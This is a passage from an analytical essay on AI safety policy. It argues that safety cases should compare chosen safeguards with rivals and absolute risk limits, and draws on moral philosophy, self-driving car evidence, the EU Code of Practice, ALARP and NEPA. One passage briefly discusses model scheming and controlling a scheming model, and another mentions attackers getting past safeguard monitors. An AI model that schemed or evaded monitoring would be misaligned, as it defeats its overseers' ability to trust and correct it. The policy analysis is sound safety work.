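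AI companies also usually choose their own baselines. By contrast, French inspectors must approve the reference system, HSE decides what counts as good practice, and NICE decides which drugs offer good value. PTIL/PSA, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, observes in a presentation that weak acceptance criteria are the right business choice for a company. A Norwegian rule nonetheless requires oil operators to write their own criteria, a practice that *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) disputes. PTIL/PSA sees ALARP as the alternative, but finds it hard to make work unless someone regulates the process. Anyone proposing to apply ALARP to AI would have to say who outside the company would judge what was practicable.

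France already applies its rule to automated road passenger transport, such as driverless shuttles, through STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025). A shuttle has a defined job and human-driven vehicles to compare it with, while a general-purpose model often lacks both. If a system has no comparable predecessor, STRMTG requires an explicit analysis showing that it meets a safety target fixed in advance.

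## Must one choose the best measure, or is a good one enough?

French tram designers and British employers have to meet legal standards, but some safety measures go beyond what the law requires. A company might voluntarily pay for outside safety research, for example. In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton challenged the intuitive idea that someone who didn't have to help at all can't do wrong by helping less than they could have.

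Horton imagines a building about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is too much to require of you. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other without losing anything more. If both judgments are right, it seems to follow that you ought to save neither child rather than save only one. That is hard to believe, because one more child would die.

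Saving one child is better than the baseline of doing nothing but worse than the best available option. The case suggests that beating the baseline doesn't justify choosing an option when a better one is known and requires no greater sacrifice. It also shows that requiring the best option can easily lead to a conclusion that discourages people from helping.

### What to do if you won't do the best

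Horton's solution is that what you owe depends on whether you are willing to make the sacrifice. If you aren't willing to lose your arms, you may save neither child. If you are willing, losing them doesn't excuse you, so you ought to save both. If you still won't save both, you ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, finds two difficulties with this view. It implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond their duty, since being willing to make the sacrifice creates the duty. It is also more lenient towards selfish people than generous ones. For example, if two people keep their arms, and only one was willing to lose them, only that person did wrong.

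Pummer instead rejects the inference that, because one option is permissible and another is wrong, someone who won't do the best thing should choose the permissible one. In one of his cases, you can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second to save the same hundred and also keep another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button kills you by dropping you into a pit of red-hot coals. You may press neither, and it would be wrong to press the first when the second requires the same sacrifice. But it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second button that they must let a hundred children die rather than press the first.

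His rule for the original case is that you ought to save both children or neither, but if you aren't going to save both, you may save one or neither. Keeping your arms is a good reason to do nothing, but you have no good reason to save one child instead of two. The rule also applies when the second-best option has some advantage of its own, such as when you could save either one child or five different children by making the same sacrifice.

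Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains more directly why saving only one is wrong. Your right to refuse protects only your arms, so once you give them up, you have a duty to save both children.

Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, apply similar reasoning to charity. You may not have to give, but if you do give, you ought to choose the charity that would do the most good with your gift. Pummer thinks that any right people have to use their own money as they please is too limited to justify saving one person instead of many at the same cost.

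Even if this is correct, criticizing second-best help could have bad effects. Suppose one company funds mediocre safety research and another funds none. If critics attack only the first, funding nothing becomes the safer choice for a company's conscience and reputation. Under Pummer's rule, critics can say that the first company should have funded better research without implying that it should have funded nothing, though other companies may not interpret the criticism that way.

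### The nonworseness claim

A principle from the literature on exploitation seems to support the company with the mediocre research. The nonworseness claim, which the philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed in the 1990s, is that if you may refuse to deal with someone at all, a deal that they accept and that benefits you both can't be morally worse than refusing. Suppose a factory owner is free not to build in a poor town. She builds there and pays $3 a day to people who would otherwise earn $2, although she could easily pay $6. Many people would say she exploits her workers, but by the nonworseness claim, this can't be worse than leaving them with $2.

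One can accept the claim and still think the wage is wrong. Saving one of two children is no worse than saving neither, but it is wrong if you could have saved both. Similarly, the factory may be better than no factory, but once the owner has hired workers, she may still owe them more.

The claim gives little support to a company that releases a dangerous AI model with weak safeguards. It covers deals that benefit everyone involved and that everyone accepts, and the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have neither benefited nor agreed. The company is also more like the owner of the collapsing building than like Horton's rescuer, who happens to be nearby. It may be free not to release the model, but it doesn't follow that releasing the model with weak safeguards is permissible.

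Pummer's discussion of what people ought to do when they are set on doing wrong is more useful here. Nobody should murder, but someone who is going to murder ought to do it gently. Likewise, if a company is going to release a dangerous model when it shouldn't, it ought to use the best safeguard its budget allows. If it won't do that, it ought to use a weaker safeguard rather than none. The release is still unacceptable, even though the safeguard makes it less harmful.

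### When to stop looking

Horton's rescuer knows that there are two children and that saving the second requires no extra sacrifice. A developer choosing a safeguard often doesn't know all the options or how well they work, and finding out takes time.

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and information can't compare every option. He described a more realistic procedure, which he called satisficing. You decide what would be good enough, examine options one at a time, and take the first that meets that standard. You raise the standard if good options are easy to find and lower it if they are hard to find.

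One way to set the standard is to keep looking for as long as the expected gain from examining another option exceeds the cost of looking and waiting. For a safeguard, this means testing another candidate if

T × G > W + S,

where G is the expected yearly reduction in risk from the test, T is the number of years the safeguard would be in use, W is the extra risk while the developer waits, and S is the risk that the testers could have removed by doing other work.

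Suppose a system has a 10 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident each year, and the developer has found a monitor that would lower this to 6. Testing a second monitor would take a month. The developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it is no better, a 30% chance that it would lower the risk to 5, and a 20% chance that it would lower it to 3. The expected yearly gain is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9 in 1,000,

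or 1.8 over two years of use. A month without the first monitor adds about 0.33 to the risk, and the testers could have removed 0.4 elsewhere, so the cost is 0.73 and the test is worthwhile.

| Situation | Expected gain (in 1,000) | Cost of looking and waiting (in 1,000) | Test another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best monitor so far leaves 6, none installed | 1.8 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Best so far leaves 5, none installed | 0.8 | 0.82 | No |
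| Best so far leaves 5 and is already running | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Best so far leaves 6, none installed, any monitor obsolete after six months | 0.45 | 0.73 | No |

If the second monitor leaves a risk of 5, the developer should stop searching, even though a third with the same odds might leave only 3. A risk of 5 is good enough because the gain from finding a better monitor would probably not justify the search. But if the second monitor is easy to replace, like the monthly services in the earlier budget example, the developer can install it now and keep searching.

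The last row shows why a long search makes less sense when models change quickly. The odds in the example are guesses, and a developer that has tested several disappointing monitors should expect less from the next one.

Effort spent responding to a change can be wasted if circumstances change again. Khan and Stinchcombe (2015), in *The Virtues of Hesitation*, study when it is better to delay such a response. In some situations, waiting is best only if the next change becomes less likely as time passes without one, and in others only if it becomes more likely. A developer might therefore wait to build a new monitor if a major model release has just happened and several quick updates usually follow, or if another major release is expected soon.

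Satisficing is harder to defend as a theory of what is right than as a way to search. In "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006), the philosopher Ben Bradley objects that a moral theory requiring only good-enough results would let people prevent better results for no reason. Suppose a risk of 5 in 1,000 counts as good enough, and the developer already runs a monitor that reduces the risk to 3 in 1,000. Such a theory would let the developer switch to a monitor that leaves the risk at 5 in 1,000, even if switching saved no money or time. Bradley argues that adding a condition about personal sacrifice doesn't fix the problem.

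Philosophers make a similar argument about rationality. If one option is better than another in every way, any reason to choose the worse option is a stronger reason to choose the better one. *We Are Optimizers* points out that this begs the question against a satisficer, who may not accept that a better result always gives a stronger reason to choose it.

Simon's procedure avoids Bradley's objection if the only reason to stop searching is the time and resources that further search would take. That reason doesn't apply to a developer that already knows of a better monitor at the same price. Like Horton's rescuer, who can see both children, the developer doesn't need to search any further to find the better option.

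### The cost of waiting for safer cars

The best-known estimate of the harm that waiting can cause concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND compared allowing the cars on American roads once they are 10%, 75%, or 90% safer than the average human driver. More than 37,000 people died on those roads in 2016.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model they used. Its inputs include how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, how much they increase travel, and how much ordinary cars improve. The model doesn't predict any of these. It calculates how many people would die each year, with and without self-driving cars, under whatever assumptions the user chooses. Leaving out changes in travel and in ordinary cars, the lives saved in a year are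 roughly

D × a × s,

where D is the number of deaths with human drivers, a is the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, and s is how much safer they are.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios. In one, people can buy cars that are 10% safer than human drivers in 2020. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of miles after 40 years. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which take only 30 years to reach 80% of miles. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000, so about 520,000 more people die if regulators wait. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

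Very little of this difference comes from the first cars being 10% safer. If D is 37,000 and those cars cover 1% of miles, they save 37 lives a year. Cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles save about 26,600. Early introduction does well in the model because the cars improve and spread sooner. The same reasoning could support releasing cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers, if this made later cars safer sooner.

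Kalra and Groves had reservations about the most permissive rule. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and said the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Even if a backlash would end the technology for good, and only early introduction risked causing one, the figures above imply that early introduction would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above about 47%. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company, but says this had no influence on the report.

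### What safety engineers replied

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), safety engineer Koopman and law professor Widen agree that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as human drivers, but don't think this is enough. They object to exposing today's road users to extra danger so that future ones will be safer. In 2018, a test vehicle killed a pedestrian much sooner than one would expect from human death rates.

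They also question the baseline. The average for human drivers includes trips in 12-year-old cars, on dangerous roads, in snow, and by drunk drivers. A new self-driving car on an empty city street in good weather should do better than that average. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest.

A new car's other equipment can make a dangerous computer driver look safe. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. These cars beat the baseline, but the same cars with human drivers would be safer still, and cheaper. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis that found something similar for an early driver-assistance feature. Crash rates were an estimated 11% higher with the feature on than off, but still well below the national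 average.

The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that, especially if an affordable design change could prevent those deaths. The law doesn't excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone just because he has saved lives elsewhere, and Koopman and Widen think it should treat computer drivers the same way. They add that a single faulty software update could cause many serious crashes before the company withdrew it. Such an event is hard to predict from past averages.

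A threshold of 10% would also be almost impossible to check in advance. Americans have about one road death per 74 million miles driven. If that rate is known exactly and deaths are independent, a fleet that is truly 90% safer must drive about 350 million miles to have a nine-in-ten chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet that is 10% safer must drive about 60 billion miles. A stricter threshold delays the benefits, but regulators can tell much sooner whether a car has met it.

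### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now provides much better evidence than RAND had in 2017. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. That is about 180 injury crashes instead of more than 1,000, and three serious or fatal ones instead of nearly 60.

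These figures address some of the engineers' concerns. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and adjusts the human benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%, so the cars show no sign of having shifted danger from passengers to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen had worried that cautious robotaxis would be hit from behind more often, but front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by 48%, though this was the smallest improvement.

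The baseline still matters a great deal. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but its reported improvement is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because San Francisco's benchmark is nearly three times as high. The comparison is with an average human driver, not a sober one in a new car with automatic brakes. The benchmark also excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. At the national average rate, human drivers would have caused only about four deaths over this distance, which is too few to conclude much about deaths alone.

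Waymo's safety record weakens one of RAND's main assumptions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report as expecting that large safety improvements before deployment might be slow and difficult. Yet Waymo's cars passed the 75% threshold for injury crashes in less than one ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. A rule requiring a 75% improvement before mass sales might therefore have delayed the cars much less than RAND feared, at least on city streets. A rule against any driverless trips on public roads would have done far more harm, because Waymo could not have collected this evidence.

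Kalra and Groves also assumed that the cars would keep improving, which is true on average but less certain for particular faults. In November 2026, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over incidents in which the cars passed stopped school buses. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo had finished installing a software fix a year earlier, and most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier investigation happened after that. The query is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The Machine Record, a website that catalogues such cases, notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

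The same website's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes a second problem. California barred the cars from state freeways after three of them drove into closed construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The state called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The 82% reduction in injury crashes still counts in the cars' favor, but it doesn't excuse these incidents. Regulators can let the cars keep operating on city streets while requiring the company to fix specific faults.

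### Imperfect safeguards for advanced AI

RAND's argument applies better to AI safeguards than to AI models. Human drivers are already killing people, so more will die if a safer replacement is delayed. Similarly, once a model is in public use, people may be harmed while its developer waits for a perfect filter. Releasing a new model, however, often adds a danger that its benefits have to outweigh. Developers also couldn't learn from an AI catastrophe that ended civilization, as carmakers can from crashes that each harm a few people.

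AI safety researchers disagree about how much imperfection to accept. Some think that if AI systems surpass top human experts within a few years, companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases, which would show that the chance of catastrophe is very small. To make one, a company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable governments and rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. If good test results lowered the estimated chance of scheming to 3%, meeting a limit of 0.25% would require a further twelvefold reduction, perhaps by showing that the company could control a scheming model.

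These researchers don't expect companies to stop for the years this might take, and companies have so far paused only for weeks or months. Like Anthropic, they doubt that a careful company would reduce the overall danger by stopping alone. They would therefore put more effort into safeguards that help under time pressure, tests that show which safeguard works best, and tests that could produce clear evidence of danger. They place much less value on a test that could support a safety case but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it went badly.

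Others answer that accepting weak safeguards removes the pressure to develop better ones. A company that must show its system is safe before using it has a strong reason to invest in safety research, while a company that only has to improve on the present has a much weaker one. Safety cases are fairly easy to make for models that can't do much harm, so requiring them early could make it normal to refuse a dangerous model later. If nobody can make a convincing case for such a model, that is important evidence about the danger. Nobody would board an aeroplane with a 1% chance of crashing, and many researchers who predict that companies will accept such risks find them horrifying.

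Much of the disagreement is about whether a partial measure makes a better one less likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without new safeguards, 7% with a partial one and 1% under a strict standard. If campaigners reject the partial safeguard, they win the strict standard with probability q, so the average risk is (10 − 9q)%.

If accepting the partial safeguard rules out the strict standard, the risk stays at 7%, and holding out is better when q, the chance of getting the strict standard by holding out, is above one-third. If accepting it halves that chance, holding out is better only when q is above one-half. If accepting it doesn't affect that chance, the risk is (7 − 6q)%, and accepting is better unless the strict standard is certain.

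Nobody knows these probabilities for AI. Driverless taxis are an encouraging example, because companies still faced pressure to improve them after they were allowed to operate. But their regulators could order recalls and close roads to the cars, and few governments have similar powers over advanced AI models. Where governments lack those powers, a developer can make a partial safeguard less likely to become permanent by adopting it with an expiry date, after which the developer must install something better or withdraw the model.

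## What should a safety case have to compare?

A developer that adopts a partial safeguard with an expiry date will later have to decide what to replace it with. That decision is easier if the original safety case recorded which other safeguards the developer considered and how well they worked. Current rules and guidance call for a lot of information about the safeguards developers chose, but very little about the ones they rejected.

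### What the EU Code asks for

The most detailed requirements are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, published on 10 July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is for the makers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

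*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each company to explain in advance how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and to release the model only if they are. Companies usually do this by defining levels of capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards.

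This is a test of absolute risk, so a company can't pass it just by beating a baseline. But each company sets its own limit, and may express the risk in words such as "moderate". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator sets the limit. There, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The paper also finds that AI companies often leave out the safety margin.

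The Code sets a lower standard for safeguards than for the methods companies use to test a model and estimate its risks. Those methods must be at least "state of the art", whereas safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, and must hold up against attackers. An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art too, but a company could still use the best available test on a safeguard that is far from the best available.

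The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that AI developers accept as best at the time, so a good safeguard that the whole industry overlooks doesn't count. American product liability law is stricter about mistakes that a whole industry shares.

Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that makes a baseline comparison, between the model's risks with safeguards in place and its risks when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. The company must also describe each safeguard and its limitations and, if the AI Office asks, justify its choice of a method. It doesn't have to name the methods it rejected or report how they performed. The security rules come closest to requiring a comparison between measures, because they list specific measures, and a company that replaces one must show that the substitute achieves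 the same objective.

### Two exceptions based on comparison

Under the Code, a company can skip the outside evaluations and the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The company must know the reference model's design and safeguards well, and have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature likely to raise the risk materially.

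This resembles the French rule for trams, but the French reference system must have run for two years without revealing a safety defect. An AI model that went on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference without such a record. A newer reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment. This requirement limits the danger of drift. However, Samwald and colleagues let companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, and many such increases could add up.

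The second exception exempts a model from the rules on security against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The threshold therefore rises whenever someone releases a more capable open-weight model, however dangerous that model is. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is better at most tasks but the other is better at, say, virology.

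### British guidance and the proposals for ALARP

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends five steps for AI developers. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The paper also recommends that outsiders help gather or check the evidence. A developer could follow all five steps without testing any alternative safeguards.

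*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later paper from the AI Security Institute, connects such tests to absolute risk. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and the developer enters the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how much real misuse that effort would deter. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use this method in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* to argue that an imaginary developer's safeguards keep the risk low. A developer could also run the model once for each rival safeguard and compare the estimates, with little extra work once it had the test results.

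Several researchers would go further and apply ALARP, the British standard for workplace risks. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended it while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The European Commission wanted companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper argued that, in practice, this would make the amount of risk society had to bear depend on a vague "state of the art". *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the rule to complex models in engineering. It counts a model's benefits along with the harm from wrong or misused outputs, so that engineers can compare approaches numerically.

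*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes ALARP for the most capable AI models. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the harm seems infinite and no release could ever be justified. ALARP is meant to avoid this because the test is whether a further reduction in risk is worth the sacrifice.

But ALARP could require enormous spending when the risk is human extinction. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent an average of 8,000 deaths a year. At the £2.5 million per death that British pipeline operators use, that is worth £20 billion a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 a company might have to spend up to £200 billion. A company would have to adopt almost any safeguard it could afford if someone could show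 that it lowered the risk by one in a million. Nobody can currently measure a change that small, so the rule would be most useful for harms that are less extreme and easier to estimate.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers document every action they took to address the remaining risk. In their example, a model knows about chemical and biological weapons because its training data covers them. They say the scale of the data makes it impossible to design this risk out completely, then turn to training the finished model to behave safely. Complete removal may be impossible, but O'Brien and colleagues filtered out much of the relevant biology with little downside. A developer that had to report the alternatives it rejected would need to explain why it hadn't done the same.

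### What is still missing

Ziosi and colleagues treat how to choose between options such as deploying, delaying, restricting access and adding safeguards as an unsolved problem. Other industries have many methods for making such choices, including cost-benefit analysis and testing each option against a wide range of possible futures, but hardly anyone has tried them on advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions where uncertainty is great and harms are hard to quantify.

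Lee and colleagues found that at most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring after release. They would require every comparative safety case to list its comparators, thresholds and the events that would trigger a new assessment. This would make weak baselines easier to spot, but a developer could still list only the comparators that its safeguard beats.

These gaps matter more as governments come to rely on companies' own safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly use such documents to hold developers to account.

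### Ten things to report

The table combines the recommendations in this guidance with lessons from tests of AI safeguards and from other industries. Items marked "Synthesis" are not among those recommendations.

| What the developer reports | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| An absolute limit on risk, and whether the model meets it with a margin for error | Samwald and colleagues |
| Results against no safeguard and against current practice | Samwald and colleagues for no safeguard, synthesis for current practice |
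| Results against the strongest simple rival | Synthesis |
| Results against the best alternative and the best combination at equal cost | Synthesis, though ALARP comes close |
| The effects of delaying, restricting or cancelling the release | Options from Ziosi and colleagues, duty to report them from synthesis |
| Matched tests of the rivals | Synthesis |
| Full costs, including staff time and wrongful refusals | ALARP for money, time and trouble, synthesis for refusals |
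| The uncertainty in each estimate | Samwald and colleagues |
| The reason for rejecting each serious rival | Synthesis, with a precedent in US environmental law |
| A date for review, and events that would bring it forward | Samwald and colleagues, AI Security Institute and Lee and colleagues |

The limit should specify what it counts. For a single model, it could be the yearly chance that someone uses the model in a serious attack, without subtracting attacks that another company's model might have made possible. Someone other than the developer should set or approve the limit, because a developer that sets its own can choose one its model already meets.

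A simple alternative is something a competent engineer could set up in a few days, such as a better prompt, a linear probe or a cap on requests. It needs as much tuning as the new method. Otherwise the comparison will make the new method look better than it is, as happened in some early tests of sparse autoencoders.

The best alternative may be a different kind of safeguard. According to Ziosi and colleagues, engineers in other industries first try to eliminate a danger through design, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions and warnings. AI developers can't assume the same order, since filtering training data works better against some dangers than others, but they can use these categories as a checklist of what to compare. If every alternative being compared is an output filter, the developer should add at least one that changes the training data or who gets access.

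Ten safeguards can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the option of using none, which is too many to test. A developer can instead test the full set, then test it again with each safeguard removed on its own, for a total of eleven tests. If removing a safeguard makes no difference, its budget may be better spent elsewhere. But this method can mislead when two safeguards stop the same attacks, because removing either one has no effect while removing both could be disastrous. The developer should therefore also remove each pair it suspects of overlapping and test the remaining safeguards.

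### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Its regulator requires that the chance of someone using the model in a serious attack be at most 2 in 1,000 per year, even at the top of the plausible range. The company proposes to add a large monitoring model. The figures are invented, and the costs are in addition to those of current practice.

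| Option | Extra cost | Yearly risk (in 1,000) | Plausible range | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 20 | 14 to 28 | No |
| Current practice | 0 | 12 | 8 to 17 | No |
| Simple rival: a linear probe | 2 | 7 | 5 to 10 | No |
| Proposed monitor | 10 | 6 | 4 to 9 | No |
| Best combination: probe, small filter and account checks | 10 | 3 | 2 to 5 | No |
| Proposed monitor, vetted users only | 14 | 1.5 | 1 to 2.25 | No |
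| Best combination, vetted users only | 14 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.25 | Yes |
| No release | 0 | 0 | – | Yes |

The company could truthfully announce that its monitor cuts the risk by 70% compared with no safeguard and by half compared with current practice. But the probe achieves five-sixths of the monitor's improvement over current practice at a fifth of the cost, and the combination costs the same as the monitor and leaves half as much risk. None of the three meets the limit if the company releases the model to everyone.

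Let m be the proposed measure, b current practice, c the best rival at the same cost, and L the limit. The safety case could then report three differences:

gain over the baseline = R(b) − R(m) = 12 − 6 = 6,

shortfall against the best rival = R(m) − R(c) = 6 − 3 = 3,

excess over the limit = (top of the range for m) − L = 9 − 2 = 7.

A baseline argument includes only the gain. It leaves out the shortfall, which shows that the company should choose a different safeguard, and the excess, which shows that the company shouldn't release the model to everyone with this safeguard.

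Restricting access to vetted users removes three-quarters of the risk in this example. The best estimate is then below the limit with the proposed monitor, but only the combination brings the whole range below it. Whether the company can release the model even to vetted users therefore depends on which safeguard it chooses. The company could also delay the general release and look for something better, as long as it treats any forecast improvement as a guess until it has tested the result.

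The ranges for the monitor and the combination overlap slightly, but most of the uncertainty in them comes from how many attackers there are and how much harm they do, which affects both safeguards alike. A matched test, in which both face the same attacks, can settle which is better. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the monitor misses 60 and the combination misses 30, including 25 that the monitor also misses. The combination then catches 35 attacks that the monitor misses, and the monitor catches 5 that the combination misses. If the two were equally good and the attacks were independent, a split this uneven would happen about once in 700,000 tests.

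The table leaves out the benefits of the model. If vetting excludes thousands of small businesses that would have used it to fix their own software, the company should report that too. The regulator might then decide to change the limit, but it should do so openly and give its reasons, since otherwise any popular product could justify an exception.

### What happened when American agencies had to list alternatives

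The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to record alternatives since 1970. An agency must prepare an environmental impact statement for certain infrastructure projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. The statement must cover the project's significant environmental effects and identify feasible alternatives that could reduce them, according to the Supreme Court opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*.

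The agency has to consider less damaging options but doesn't have to choose one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that welcomes a narrower reading of the law, argues that some lower courts turned this procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating major projects. Opponents could search a long document for an effect or option it had left out and ask a court to overturn the approval.

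The Supreme Court made this harder in May 2025 with *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The agency that approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin had written an impact statement of about 3,600 pages, which an appeals court found inadequate. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports that the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. The Court held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of separate projects before and after the railway in the supply chain.

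In a majority opinion that only five justices joined, the Supreme Court summed up the judges' role in one word, "Deference", according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains that courts should now accept an agency's choice of alternatives, and how much detail it gives about them, if both fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". The law firm Pillsbury reads the decision as limiting courts to checking whether the agency considered the relevant consequences and feasible alternatives at all.

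This history suggests that a comparison requirement can go wrong in two ways. If critics can block a decision over any option the developer left out, the developer will write thousands of pages to protect itself, and useful safeguards may arrive late. If reviewers accept any list of options that looks reasonable, the developer can do the paperwork and ignore it. The absolute limit helps with the second problem because, unlike NEPA, it would forbid some choices however well the developer documented them.

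The decision also suggests a sensible way to handle honest mistakes. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* points out that a court that sends a faulty review back to the agency doesn't always have to suspend the project in the meantime. Similarly, if a safety case leaves out a good rival but the model is clearly within the limit, the regulator could let people keep using the model and require the missing test within a few months. If the omission casts doubt on whether the model meets the limit, the regulator has a much stronger reason to suspend it.

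The Court's narrow view of which effects count is a poorer guide for AI. The railway agency had no control over separate oil projects, but an AI developer decides who can use its model and with what safeguards. Misuse by those users is often the main risk, so a safety case that left it out would be almost useless.

### Sham alternatives

A developer could satisfy the requirement by comparing its preferred safeguard only with alternatives it expects to perform worse. Government agencies have been accused of limiting alternatives in a similar way. In a 1997 case, the US Army Corps of Engineers had approved a new reservoir to supply both the city of Marion, Illinois, and a nearby water district. It had defined the project's purpose as supplying both from a single source, which ruled out using two smaller sources. A federal appeals court rejected the analysis because the Corps had never examined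 whether a single source was necessary.

An AI developer could exclude data filtering and restricted access from the comparison by defining its goal as "choosing the best output filter". The safety case should therefore define the goal as reducing a particular harm, such as successful cyberattacks.

A regulator or an independent evaluator could name one rival that the developer has to test, and the developer could publish its list of rivals and its scoring method before it sees the results. These precautions can't guarantee a good list, because the regulator or evaluator may not know about the best option either.

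Even an honest list can become a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They want developers to build the case throughout a model's development. That is also the best time to compare safeguards, because a developer who first considers filtering the training data a week before release would have to retrain the model to do it.

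### Burden and secrecy

Comparing safeguards well takes time. The EU Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 working days, so testing five alternatives one after another could take about five months, and the developer might have to hold back a useful safeguard in the meantime. Running the tests in parallel would be faster but would need more staff, who could otherwise have worked on the safeguards.

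Much of this work can be shared. Once a developer has collected a large set of attacks, running another automated filter on them takes little extra work, and evaluators could test common safeguards once for the whole industry. Expensive human testing can wait until automated tests have eliminated the weaker alternatives. Small companies would benefit most from shared tests, and Samwald and colleagues already allow them to submit less detailed reports.

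Developers also have good reasons to keep some results secret. A table showing which attacks get past which filter would help attackers, and a list of rejected ideas might help competitors. The Code addresses a similar problem by having developers give the AI Office the full report and publish only a summary, without details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. The same approach would work for rejected alternatives. A developer could tell the public that it tested four kinds of safeguard at equal cost, that the one it chose came second, and why it chose that one, while showing the attacks only to the regulator.

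This requires the public to trust the regulator. If the regulator has too few technical staff to repeat any of the tests, a confidential comparison may be little better than none. In their statement, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter called for expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### Risks with no common measure

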